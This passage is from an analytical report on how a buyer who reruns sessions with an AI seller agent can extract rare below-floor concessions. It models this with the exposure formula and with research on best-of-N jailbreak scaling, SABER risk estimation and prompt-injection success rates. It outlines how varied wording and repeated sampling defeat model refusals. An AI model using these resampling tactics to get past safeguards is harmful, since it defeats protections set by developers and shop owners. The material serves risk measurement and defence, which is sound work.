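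Suppose that half of all shops have agents that concede in 2% of sessions, half have agents that never do, and the buyer can't tell which kind he has met. His average chance of a concession in one session is still 1%, and his average price after one session is still 936.6. But after 100 sessions, his chance of having seen at least one concession is 43%, compared with 63% if every agent conceded in 1% of sessions, and his average best price is 778 instead of 715. Sessions with any one shop may be independent given its rate, but their results are correlated for a buyer who doesn't know the rate.

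Such a buyer learns from failed sessions. If a session costs 1 and he holds an offer near 915, he should stop after a little over 80 sessions without a concession, when the odds that this agent never concedes are more than five to one.

### Retrying in sequence

A buyer with enough time can copy any parallel plan by running the same sessions one after another. He can also stop as soon as he gets a good price, or change his approach after a failure. The best sequential plan therefore cannot do worse than the best parallel one if the delay does not hurt him. Xu and Zhu note that in their own model, launching in sequence would be at least as good if the buyer could retry a failed negotiation at once and at negligible cost, so their results apply only when every session must start before any answer arrives.

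With the invented seller and a session cost of 1, a buyer who has to open all his sessions together does best with about 115 of them. He pays 698 for the product on average and about 116 for the sessions, 814 in all, and nearly a third of such buyers still get no concession. The sequential buyer spends less, 700, because he doesn't pay for any sessions after the one that succeeds.

The buyer can also open sessions in batches. If he opens ten together, waits for the results and opens ten more only if none has ended at 600, he spends about 705 on average and finishes in roughly a tenth of the time he would need running them one by one. A deadline long enough for a dozen rounds would add little to what he spends, so delay doesn't really protect sellers who answer within minutes.

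Xu and Zhu note that the first version of AgenticPay, a 111-task test of negotiating agents, directly compares sequential and parallel bargaining. The sessions were with different sellers, so the comparison concerns shopping around, not repeated attempts on one agent. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version with 160 tasks.

In the first version, language models did not seem to benefit automatically from having more sellers. Claude Opus 4.5's average buyer's score was 62.5 with one seller and 61.0 with several. GPT-5.2 went from 59.4 to 57.6 and Gemini-3-Flash from 61.3 to 61.8. Each average covers only 13 or 14 tasks, and the tasks differ between the two settings, so these small changes mean little. Still, a buyer who used the extra sellers well should have gained noticeably. In the later version, the average joint welfare score fell from 36.4 in two-sided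 bargaining to 30.7 in larger markets, and Liu, Gu and colleagues suggest that coordinating parallel conversations is part of the difficulty.

A resampling buyer can avoid that difficulty. He can run each session with a separate copy of the same agent that has no information about the other sessions, then use a few lines of ordinary code to keep the lowest price.

### The state of direct evidence

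The prices above for 10 or 100 sessions are calculated from an invented distribution, because there is no published experiment in which one buyer resamples one language-model seller.

*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) comes closer than most studies to this setting. In it, a broker who needs a load moved bargains with carriers over the rate. The study ran a language-model broker through 2,250 negotiations, ten for each of 225 combinations of carrier, load and pricing condition, to capture random variation. In another 6,750 negotiations, apparently 30 per combination, an algorithmic broker bargained with carriers played by language models. There the language model is the seller, as in the running example.

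Data of this kind could show how much the best of ten or thirty results differs from the average, but someone would have to go back to the individual results and take the best one in each group. The study's main measures are the share of negotiations that end in agreement, the broker's average savings, the number of rounds and how often a broker withdraws an earlier offer.

*E-Commerce Bench* removes this variation on purpose. It avoids suppliers played entirely by a language model because random sampling would change their prices from run to run, and an eloquent buyer could talk them below their own price floor. The paper warns that the business simulation could then turn into "a jailbreaking contest". This reasoning supports the premise that results vary between sessions, and it suggests that the worst results can go beyond the owner's limit. But the paper gives no rate for either problem,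 and a buyer's gain from resampling depends on those rates.

Measuring how often an agent makes a rare concession would take many more repetitions than these studies used. A researcher has to run the same negotiation 299 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one concession from an agent that concedes in 1% of sessions.

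## The power law in best-of-N attacks and how far it applies to bargaining

According to the exposure formula, a buyer with 1,000 independent sessions is almost certain to get a concession from an agent that concedes 1% of the time. Researchers have used thousands of attempts in another setting, to get models to answer harmful requests they were trained to refuse. In these best-of-N attacks, success rises much more slowly than the formula predicts for a single rate. The share of requests that still fail after N attempts roughly follows a power law, proportional to N^(−b). Whether a resampling buyer would face the same slow rise depends on what causes the power law.

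### Ten thousand attempts per request

The power law for attacks comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* by Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024). They sent each of 159 harmful requests to a model up to 10,000 times, randomly varying the text each time and stopping once the model gave a harmful answer. Software flagged harmful answers, and the researchers checked each one by hand.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests (one in 159) when asked once in plain wording. That rose to 41% with 100 varied attempts per request and 78% with 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% with 10,000 attempts. These models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The way the success rate rises with the number of attempts is the more useful result.

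That shape would be surprising if all requests were equally hard. In that case, since 41% succeeded within 100 attempts, nearly all should have succeeded within 10,000, but more than a fifth still failed.

Hughes and colleagues described the curve with the formula

−log(success) = a × N^(−b)

where success is the share of requests with at least one harmful answer after N attempts, and a and b are constants that they estimated for each model. When success is close to 1, −log(success) nearly equals the share of requests that still fail, so the formula describes how that share shrinks. The two are further apart at lower success rates: at 41%, −log(success) is 0.89 and the share that fails is 0.59.

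The figures of 41% and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28 and a is about 3.2. With b this small, an attacker needs about twelve times as many attempts to halve −log(success).

The value of b was similar for many models, while a varied a lot. The formula fit well, though attack success on GPT-4o rose slightly faster than it predicts at large N. Attack success on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levelled off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the software, which sometimes stopped an attack too early because of an answer that the manual check later rejected.

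### Plain repetition and varied wording

A resampling buyer can send the same messages in every session or change them. Hughes and colleagues compared the two approaches for harmful requests, with 500 attempts per request. The figures below for identical wording are calculated from the ratios they report.

| Model | Varied wording | Identical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | about 19% |
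| GPT-4o | 56% | about 2.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24% | about 7% |

Repeating the same prompt raised the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.6% to about 19%, purely through randomness in the model's replies. Varying the wording worked much better on all three models, and Hughes and colleagues suggest this is because it makes the model's possible answers more diverse.

At temperature zero, repeating an identical request gained almost nothing over 500 attempts, but varying the wording still worked. After 10,000 attempts, the success rate was lower at temperature zero than at temperature one by only 0.7 points for Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Setting an agent's temperature to zero may therefore stop a buyer who pastes in the same messages each time, but the buyer can respond by rewriting them.

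Temperature seems to matter little for average results in bargaining. In the later version of AgenticPay, Liu, Gu and colleagues found that temperature had no systematic effect on the overall score. Results also differed little between three random seeds compared with the differences between models. These are averages over many tasks and may hide variation between individual sessions.

### Why the average falls so slowly

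By the reasoning behind the exposure formula, the failure rate for a single request is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially and eventually much faster than any power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked how this exponential decline could produce a power law.

One analysis used data from Hughes and colleagues and from an earlier study in which models made many attempts at 128 mathematics problems. For each request and problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The power law appeared only in the average, because p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, differed widely between requests and was close to zero for many of them.

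Three invented requests show how this happens. The table gives the probability that each one still fails after N attempts.

| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 90.4% | 99.0% | 74.8% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 36.6% | 90.5% | 42.4% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 12.3% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 0.002% |

Each column falls steeply once N passes 1/p. The average falls slowly up to 1,000 attempts because harder requests still fail after easier ones have succeeded. After that it falls steeply, since the list has no fourth request with a p of 0.01%. For a power law to hold over any number of attempts, the list would need to include ever harder requests.

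Schaeffer and colleagues proved how large this supply has to be. Let f(p) be the density of success rates, which describes how common requests with a rate near p are. Suppose that for small p

f(p) ≈ C × p^(b−1)

with C and b above zero. Then for large N

−log(average success) ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. For a given b, Γ(b) is just a constant.

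They also proved the converse, under mild technical conditions. If the average follows a power law with exponent b, then f(p) behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. The exponent therefore depends only on how common very small rates are. If the density levels off at a positive value as p approaches zero, b is 1. If the density grows without bound, b is below 1 and the average falls more slowly.

*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation. The average failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)^N × f(p) over all values of p. For large N, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), which is nearly zero unless p is around 1/N or smaller. Only the part of f near zero matters, so C × p^(b−1) can replace f. Substituting z = Np then turns the integral into C × N^(−b) times the integral of e^(−z) × z^(b−1), and that last integral is Γ(b). The requests that still fail after 1,000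 attempts are mostly those with a success rate below about 1 in 1,000 per attempt.

The theorem also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with the failure rate of the attacks by Hughes and colleagues falling faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request had succeeded on this model within the allowed number of attempts, so its per-attempt success rates did not cluster near zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a paper on training models with rewards, has a second theorem for such cases. If the density of success rates p near zero is at most C × exp(−c/p^α) for some positive constants C, c and α, the failure rate falls faster than any power of N.

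### Uneven concession rates in a catalogue

In a shop, products take the place of requests, and the owner wants to know how exposure rises when concession rates differ between products. Rates do differ between sellers' agents. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), leading models acting as sellers sold below cost in up to 38.3% of episodes. An open model with 30 billion parameters did so in 7.5% of episodes, and in none of 256 after special training.

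Suppose the concession rates of a shop's products follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.5 and 49.5. The average rate is then 0.5/50, or 1%. Half the products have a rate below 0.46%, about a quarter are below 0.1%, and the highest tenth are above 2.7%.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* gives the exact formula for this case. With parameters α and β, the average probability of no concession in N sessions is

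Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N))

For α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, this is very close to the square root of 49.25/(49.25 + N). The table gives the average exposure of a buyer who picks a product at random and runs all his sessions on it. The middle column uses the earlier mixture, in which half the agents concede 2% of the time and half never do, but with products in place of agents.

| Sessions | Every product at 1% | Half at 2%, half at zero | Beta(0.5, 49.5) |
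|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% | 42.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 50.0% | 78.3% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 50.0% | 93.0% |

The three shops are indistinguishable after one session and nearly so after ten. At 100 sessions, exposure in the two uneven shops is still within a percentage point. At 1,000 it differs widely, because exposure stops at 50% in the half-and-half shop but keeps rising slowly under the beta distribution. The buyer reaches 90% exposure after 230 sessions if every product has a rate of 1%, but needs 4,876 under the beta distribution.

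For a given average rate, uneven rates lower average exposure whatever their distribution, because exposure is a concave function of p, meaning each increase in p adds less exposure than the last. (The second derivative, −N(N − 1)(1 − p)^(N−2), is negative whenever N is at least 2.) For example, suppose two products have rates of 0.1% and 1.9%, and each faces 100 sessions. Their exposures are 9.5% and 85.3%, which average 47.4%. If both products had a rate of 1%, the average would be 63.4%.

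This average should not reassure an owner much, because it includes buyers who chose a product without regard to its concession rate. It applies to a buyer who wants a particular sofa and nothing else.

### A buyer who can change products

A reseller, who will take any product with a margin, can start each session with a different product. If the products' concession rates average 1%, he has a 1% chance of a concession in each new session, and his chance of getting at least one over many sessions is exactly what it would be if every product had a rate of 1%. The catalogue only needs to be long enough that he doesn't run out of new products.

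Meir and colleagues studied the same choice for a model that has a limited number of attempts to solve many problems. If the model keeps trying each problem until it solves it, and b is below 1, which they describe as the more common case, the number of solved problems grows only as the number of attempts to the power b. In their alternative, the model moves to the next problem after every failed attempt and returns to the unsolved ones later. With a large enough pool of problems, the number solved then grows in proportion to the number of attempts. They prove that moving on after every attempt is at least as good as staying longer on each problem, however difficulty is distributed.

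A failed session is evidence that a concession on that product is hard to get. Under the beta distribution, the expected concession rate is 1% for an untried product and 0.33% for one that has produced no concession in 100 sessions. A buyer who switches products after each failure needs 100 sessions on average to get a concession. A buyer who stays with one randomly chosen product needs infinitely many on average, because a few products have rates so close to zero that they dominate the average.

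A concession is also evidence of a product's rate. After one success in one session, the expected rate rises to 2.9%, so a reseller who wants more units should go back to that product. If he knew which tenth of the catalogue was weakest, he would face an average rate of about 4.3% there, need about 23 sessions for a concession, and have an exposure of nearly 99% over 100 sessions. Uneven rates thus help the owner against buyers with a fixed need but hurt him against buyers who can learn where the agent is weak.

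Changing the wording could help in the same way as changing the product. If each way of asking has its own concession rate, a buyer who always uses the same script may have picked a poor one, while a buyer who rewrites it each time gets the average rate in every session. This may explain part of the gap between varied and identical wording in the attacks. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) found that, for harmful requests, repeating one variant a few times worked about as well as using new variants, but further repeats helped less after a point that depended on the model.

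A buyer who wants a particular product can try another shop, but this helps less if agents everywhere tend to concede on the same products. Hughes and colleagues ranked harmful requests by how many attempts each one took, and found that the rankings correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 for most pairs of models, but only at 0.3 to 0.5 for pairs that included one model with an added defence. If bargaining agents behave similarly, a buyer refused by one shop should expect less from another shop that uses an ordinary model than from one whose agent works differently. Nobody has measured this for prices.

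### Whether the exponent is constant

Biroli disputes that best-of-N attacks follow a power law. He attacked open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, making up to 10,000 attempts on each harmful request. At each N he measured the local exponent, the value of b that describes how fast the failure rate is falling at that point. Under a power law it should settle at a constant, but in his data it rose from about 0.1 at N = 2 to above 2 at N between 100 and 1,000, with no sign of levelling off.

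The exponent can rise at small N even when a power law holds at large N. In the invented shop with beta-distributed rates, the local exponent is 0.08 after 10 sessions, 0.34 after 100 and 0.48 after 1,000, before it settles at 0.5. Biroli's stronger evidence against a power law is that his exponent kept rising. He explains this with a log-normal distribution of rates, in which the logarithms of the rates are normally distributed. Near zero, the density of a log-normal distribution falls faster than any power of p, so the theorem's condition fails and the exponent drifts slowly upwards.

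The choice of distribution matters fairly little for a buyer. If concession rates averaged 1% and were log-normal with the spread that Biroli estimated for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average exposure would be about 32% after 100 sessions, 73% after 1,000 and 96% after 10,000. The beta distribution gives 43%, 78% and 93%. If every product had the same 1% rate, exposure after 1,000 sessions would be 99.996%, far higher than under either distribution.

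A separate disagreement concerns what happens at very large N. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, start from the most resistant request. If some requests have success rates arbitrarily close to zero, the failure rate follows a power law. If even the most resistant request has a rate above zero, the failure rate is proportional to

e^(−μN) × N^(−ν)

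where ν plays the part of b, and e^(−μ) is the probability that one attempt on the most resistant request fails. The exponential factor eventually dominates. In their experiments with optimised attack text, success against a stronger GPT model still followed a power law, while success against the small Llama-3.2-3B rose faster.

Biroli objects that any test set is finite and so has a hardest request. Once all the others have succeeded, the average failure rate falls exponentially with that one request, as in the last row of the three-request table. When he repeated the analysis on random subsets of his requests, the exponential decline began later for larger subsets, which supports his view that the size of the test set caused the decline in his data. This result doesn't contradict the mathematics of Halder and colleagues, which concerns what follows if the most resistant request has a success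 rate above zero. A finite test can hardly distinguish the two explanations.

A shop's catalogue is also finite, so the exponential ending would actually occur there. If no product has a rate of exactly zero, average exposure eventually approaches 100% exponentially. The number of sessions needed depends on the product with the lowest rate, and that rate might be so low that no buyer runs enough sessions.

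The evidence for the drift also has weaknesses. Biroli used other models to judge which answers were harmful. One flagged 4.4% of the answers, and another flagged only 0.3% of the same answers. When people checked the flags blind, they confirmed 14% of the first model's and 79% of the second's. The exponent rose with N with both judges. Biroli did not test large commercial models.

### What carries over to bargaining

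The exposure formula should apply to bargaining wherever sessions are close to independent. The power law should not apply to one buyer negotiating with one agent for one product, because p is then a single number and the chance of getting no concession falls exponentially with the number of sessions. An owner who knows the rate for a product but uses the slower curve from the beta example would underestimate his exposure.

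The slow curve does describe the chances of a buyer who doesn't know p, like the one who couldn't tell which kind of shop he was dealing with. It also describes the average outcome for many buyers who each want a different product. Whether that average follows a power law depends on how often p is near zero, and no bargaining study has run enough sessions per product to find out.

Shops may not show the same power law as safety tests, because nobody chooses a shop's products for how hard they are to haggle over. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws appear in test sets partly because designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty, neither too easy nor too hard. They add that researchers are more likely to pay attention to neat patterns.

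A best-of-N attack either succeeds or fails, but a negotiated price can be slightly or far below the floor. Suppose that an agent with a floor of 900 sells at 890 in 5% of sessions and at 600 in 0.1%. Its concession rate is 5.1%, so exposure after 100 sessions is 99.5%, but the chance of at least one sale at 600 is only 9.5%. Exposure counts both sales equally, although the first costs the owner 10 and the second costs 300. The owner could instead calculate a separate curve for each price that matters, such as the floor and the unit cost. These curves could differ in shape, because the rates for each price may be spread differently across products.

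The power-law estimates for attacks depend on somebody's judgement of what counts as harmful, and stopping errors in the study by Hughes and colleagues made some models look safer at large N than they were. A buyer looking for a price below 900 avoids such errors because he can check the price at once, although the shop may still refuse to honour the deal.

Some agents have a concession rate of exactly zero, for instance because software rejects any deal below the floor. They never concede, however many sessions are run, so average exposure cannot rise above the share of agents that can concede. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) includes a similar limit for models that solve problems by repeated attempts. Its formula also uses a beta distribution, and it multiplies the result by a constant for the highest success rate the model can reach.

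A rate that looks like zero may also be small. If the specially trained seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* sold below cost in 1.1% of episodes, there would still be about a 1 in 17 chance of seeing no below-cost sales in 256 episodes.

A deal that a buyer has won once may be hard to win again. Hughes and colleagues took the prompts that had produced a harmful answer and sent each one another 100 times. At temperature one, they worked again 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro. This matters to a reseller who wants to repeat a deal, but not to a buyer who needs only one unit. If a winning script had similar odds with a shop's agent, the reseller would need two to seven sessions on average to get the next concession. If the script made no difference and 1% of sessions produced the concession, he would need 100 more on average.

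At temperature zero, most successful wordings worked either nearly every time or almost never. Setting the temperature to zero could therefore leave a shop vulnerable to a few scripts that reliably get a concession, and anyone who learned one could use it.

Random changes of wording may not help a buyer as much as they helped the attackers, since most changes of language had little effect in Liu's bargaining test. Hughes and colleagues found no pattern among the variants that succeeded, so their method did not require understanding the model. A bargaining session contains several messages from each side, so the result has more opportunities to vary by chance, even when the buyer's opening message stays the same.

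A bargaining session also costs more than one attempt at a harmful request because it takes several messages. Hughes and colleagues paid about $9 for up to 100 attempts at each of 159 requests on GPT-4o, or roughly a tenth of a cent per attempt. At that price, a session with ten messages would cost about a cent, which is far too little to discourage a buyer who hopes to save hundreds of dollars.

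The attacks' success rates do not carry over to bargaining. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 0.6% of harmful requests when asked once in plain wording, but its developer had trained it specifically to refuse them. Agents usually have no such training to hold a price floor. On the other hand, an attacker may need only one careless reply, whereas a buyer needs the agent to agree to a price and, in most shops, to complete a sale. The rates of below-cost sales that Zhu and colleagues measured are a better starting point for a shop's agent than any figure from the attacks.

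## Why a per-conversation score understates exposure

Zhu and colleagues measured rates of below-cost sales per conversation, counting every session once. Many tests of agents work this way. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that papers often report only first-attempt success rates, and too often from a single run. Such a score describes what happens to a customer who negotiates once. A buyer who resamples doesn't change the score, however much he gains, because he adds sessions and concessions in the same proportion.

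### Four measures of one agent

The concession rate p is the score per conversation, and two other measures cover repeated attempts. Programmers who generate code with a model use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because automatic checks can pick one working program out of many failures. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, added pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, because a company needs such an agent to be reliable in every conversation.

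Like the programmer, a resampling buyer needs only one success, in his case a concession, and he can recognise it by the price. If a concession counts as a success, pass@k is the owner's exposure over k sessions. The owner needs every session to stay within the limit, so the measure for him to watch is pass^k, with a kept limit counted as a success. This equals one minus his exposure.

The wrong measure can hide the problem. An agent that keeps its limit in 99% of sessions has a 99.9999% chance of keeping it in at least one of three sessions (pass@3), but only a 36.6% chance of keeping it in all of 100 sessions (pass^100).

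The fourth measure is the expected loss over a year's counterparties. If s is the share of customers who resample, then

expected loss = customers × ((1 − s) × p + s × exposure) × loss per concession

Suppose the invented seller has 10,000 customers a year who each want one unit, and 1% of them resample. These buyers stop at the first concession, or accept an ordinary offer if they have none after 100 sessions. The table counts only the 200 the owner loses on each unit sold at 600, which is below cost.

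| Measure | Invented seller |
|---|---|
| Concession rate per session | 1% |
| pass@100, with a concession as the success | 63.4% |
| pass^100, with a kept limit as the success | 36.6% |
| Expected loss over the year | about 32,500 |

The average score alone is not enough to calculate a real agent's pass^k, the chance that it succeeds in all k attempts. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded on 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in one attempt and on 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance, the figure for eight attempts would be 1.9%. The actual figure is much higher because tasks differ, and GPT-4o presumably got some right nearly every time and others hardly ever.

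*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when k trials share a hidden condition that shifts their success rate, pass^k is at least the average success rate raised to the power k. The same effect lowers average exposure when concession rates differ between products.

### What a clean test proves

*τ-bench* estimates pass^k from n trials as the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain no failure. If an agent concedes in one of 100 sessions, that session belongs to a tenth of all groups of ten, so the estimated exposure to ten sessions is 10%. The estimate uses only the sessions the tester ran, so if none of them ended in a concession, the estimated exposure is zero for every group size.

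A clean test proves less than that. Setting the chance of n clean sessions, (1 − p)^n, to 5% gives the highest concession rate that such a test leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean sessions, p could still be about 1%, the invented seller's rate.

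Putting this p into the exposure formula gives a highest plausible exposure of 1 − 0.05^(N/n), which depends only on N/n, the ratio of the buyer's sessions to test sessions.

| Clean sessions in the test | Highest plausible p | Exposure to 10 sessions | Exposure to 100 | Exposure to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | practically 100% |
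| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a buyer runs as many sessions as the tester did, the owner's exposure could be as high as 95%. To bring that limit down to 5%, the owner needs about 58 clean test sessions for each session the buyer may run, or roughly 5,840 for a buyer who may run 100.

The table shows upper limits, and the real exposure may be far lower. An agent that never concedes always passes a 300-session test, while one that concedes in 0.23% of sessions has an even chance of passing and a 21% exposure to 100 sessions.

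Exposure remains uncertain even when testing finds a few concessions. If three of 300 sessions end in a concession, the best estimate of p is 1%, but a 90% interval runs from 0.27% to 2.6%. Across that interval, the chance of at least one concession in 100 sessions ranges from 24% to 93%.

The meaning of a clean result also depends on how the owner spread the sessions across products. If he tested 300 randomly chosen products once each, the 1% limit applies to the average rate across the catalogue. The agent could still concede every time on one product in a hundred, because 300 random picks would miss all such products about one time in twenty. A buyer who wants one of those products would need only one session to get the concession.

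### Most customers negotiate once

Applying an exposure of 63.4% to every customer would overstate exposure, because most will probably negotiate once and then buy or leave, and their exposure is just p. The table varies the share who resample, with the same 10,000 customers and a maximum of 100 sessions each.

| Share who resample | Concessions per session | Concessions per sale | Loss over the year |
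|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1.0% | 20,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.6% | 32,500 |
| 5% | 1% | 4.1% | 82,400 |
| 100% | 1% | 63.4% | 1,268,000 |

When 1% of buyers resample, those hundred buyers cause 39% of the owner's loss. He would underestimate the loss by more than a third if he assumed that nobody resampled, and overestimate it by a factor of 39 if he assumed that everyone did. If the share of buyers who resample rose above about 1.6%, they would cause more than half of the loss.

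The concession rate per session is the same in every row because buyers who resample turn down the ordinary offers, and those failed sessions still count toward the session total. Concessions per sale do rise, and the owner can calculate that rate from his order records without knowing who resampled.

Assuming that buyers stop at 100 sessions understates the owner's loss. If sessions are nearly free and the hundred buyers all keep going until they pay 600, they cost the owner slightly more than the other 9,900 customers combined. A reseller who buys several units at that price costs the owner even more.

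There seems to be no published estimate of what share of customers resample a negotiating agent. An owner can calculate the loss for several possible shares, as in the table, and decide which losses he could afford. The share may rise after the test, once customers use software that haggles for them.

### Predicting a thousand sessions from a hundred

An owner who can't afford thousands of sessions per product has to extrapolate. Measuring each product's concession rate, putting it into the exposure formula and averaging the results understates exposure for products with no concession in the test. Their measured rate is zero, so the formula predicts that they will never produce one.

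In the invented shop, where concession rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 49.5, about 57% of products produce no concession in 100 sessions. The simple method predicts an average exposure of about 43% after 1,000 sessions, but the true figure is 78%.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, by Feng, Liu and colleagues, offers a better method called SABER. They developed this three-step method for attacks that make a model answer harmful requests.

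1. Make n attempts on each request and count the successes.
2. Find the beta distribution of success rates, with parameters α and β, under which the whole set of counts is most likely. The probability of k successes in n attempts is then proportional to B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β), where B(x, y) stands for Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y).
3. Start from the share of requests that succeeded at least once in n attempts and extend it to N attempts with

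success after N = 1 − (1 − success after n) × (n/N)^α

The last formula is the same power law, with exponent α. In the fit, a count of zero is evidence that the rate is low but does not determine how low.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using every combination of three attacks, two models and two automatic judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate after 1,000. SABER's mean error was 1.66 percentage points, and the simple method's was 12.04. For example, when an attack that randomly alters letters was used on GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate under one judge was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the simple method 77.2%. The simple method underestimated the success rate in eleven of the twelve combinations and was exactly right in the other.

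Which of two attacks succeeds more often can also depend on the number of attempts. With one attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, the letter-altering attack succeeded less often than an attack that adds a specially written ending to the request, but by 15 attempts it succeeded more often.

The ranking of sellers' agents could reverse in the same way. Suppose one agent concedes in 1% of sessions on every product, while another always concedes on 2% of products and never on the rest. The first agent looks twice as good per session. But if a buyer wants a particular product and keeps trying, the first agent's average chance of conceding at least once passes the second's at the third session and reaches 63% by the hundredth, while the second's stays at 2%. (A buyer who would take any product finds one of the second agent's weak products after about 50 tries.) The owner should therefore compare agents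 at the number of sessions he expects from a persistent buyer.

Extrapolating to bargaining needs some care because concessions are probably rarer than successful attacks. Feng and colleagues found that β was usually below 2 for attacks, and their formula is accurate in that range. For the invented shop, where β is 49.5, the formula gives 81.8% after 1,000 sessions, but the true figure is 78.3%. Their correction for such cases replaces each number of attempts N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which removes nearly all of this error.

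SABER can also work from uneven data, such as a shop's own records, in which popular products have many sessions and others only a few. With an average of 50 attempts per request, spread unevenly, it predicted a success rate of 78.3% after 200 attempts for the letter-altering attack. The true rate was 83.3%, and the simple method predicted 63.3%. Shop records also come mostly from ordinary customers, who say different things from a buyer looking for the agent's weak points, and no fit can correct for that.

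### Forecasting the weakest script

A buyer can also vary what he says, and a script the owner never tested may work far better than any he tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, where they tried to predict a model's responses to many thousands of queries from a test with a few hundred. For each query they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour. In a shop, the query is the buyer's script, and the elicitation probability is the concession rate for that script.

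A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a bad answer. Three measures of risk use this probability. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers each of the n queries once.

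Suppose buyers have 1,000 scripts. The agent concedes in 0.1% of sessions with each of 990 scripts, in 5% with each of nine others, and in 60% with the last. The worst-script risk is 60%, and only 0.1% of scripts have a concession rate above 50%, but a buyer who tries every script once has a 90.6% chance of at least one concession. If the owner made the agent immune to the worst script, that chance would still be 76.6%. Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the unwanted behavior.

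The forecasting method uses only the ten queries with the highest probabilities. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plots it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. The points near the top lie close to a straight line, so extending the line gives an estimate of the highest score in a much larger set of queries.

They tested this on four Claude models from 2024, with queries that asked for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, from 100 to 1,000 queries, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

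A factor of ten is a wide margin for a shop. If the owner forecasts a concession rate of 1% for the weakest script and the true rate is 10%, the chance of at least one concession in ten sessions with that script is 65.1%, not the 9.6% he expects. The forecast also takes more computation for bargaining. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one specific answer directly from the model, which takes a single pass. A negotiation has several turns and many possible endings, so the owner would have to run each script repeatedly. Jones and colleagues also used repeated sampling in a smaller experiment, with 100 or 500 answers per query, and many of the extreme probabilities still followed the line.

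Jones and colleagues assumed that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones. They acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. A resampling buyer does this by keeping whatever worked.

### What developers report by number of attempts

Some developers now publish success rates by number of attempts for prompt injection, which was also one of the tactics in Liu's bargaining test. Anthropic's July 2026 figures for Claude Opus 5 come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and in 2.0% within 15. The figures for the earlier Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 16.5% of cases against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

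Figures for longer series of attempts exist for older Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. VentureBeat cites the same kind of figures from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. When that model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. With safeguards, the figure for 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

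The last column of the table shows what the exposure formula would give if every case had the same success rate.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula with a single rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
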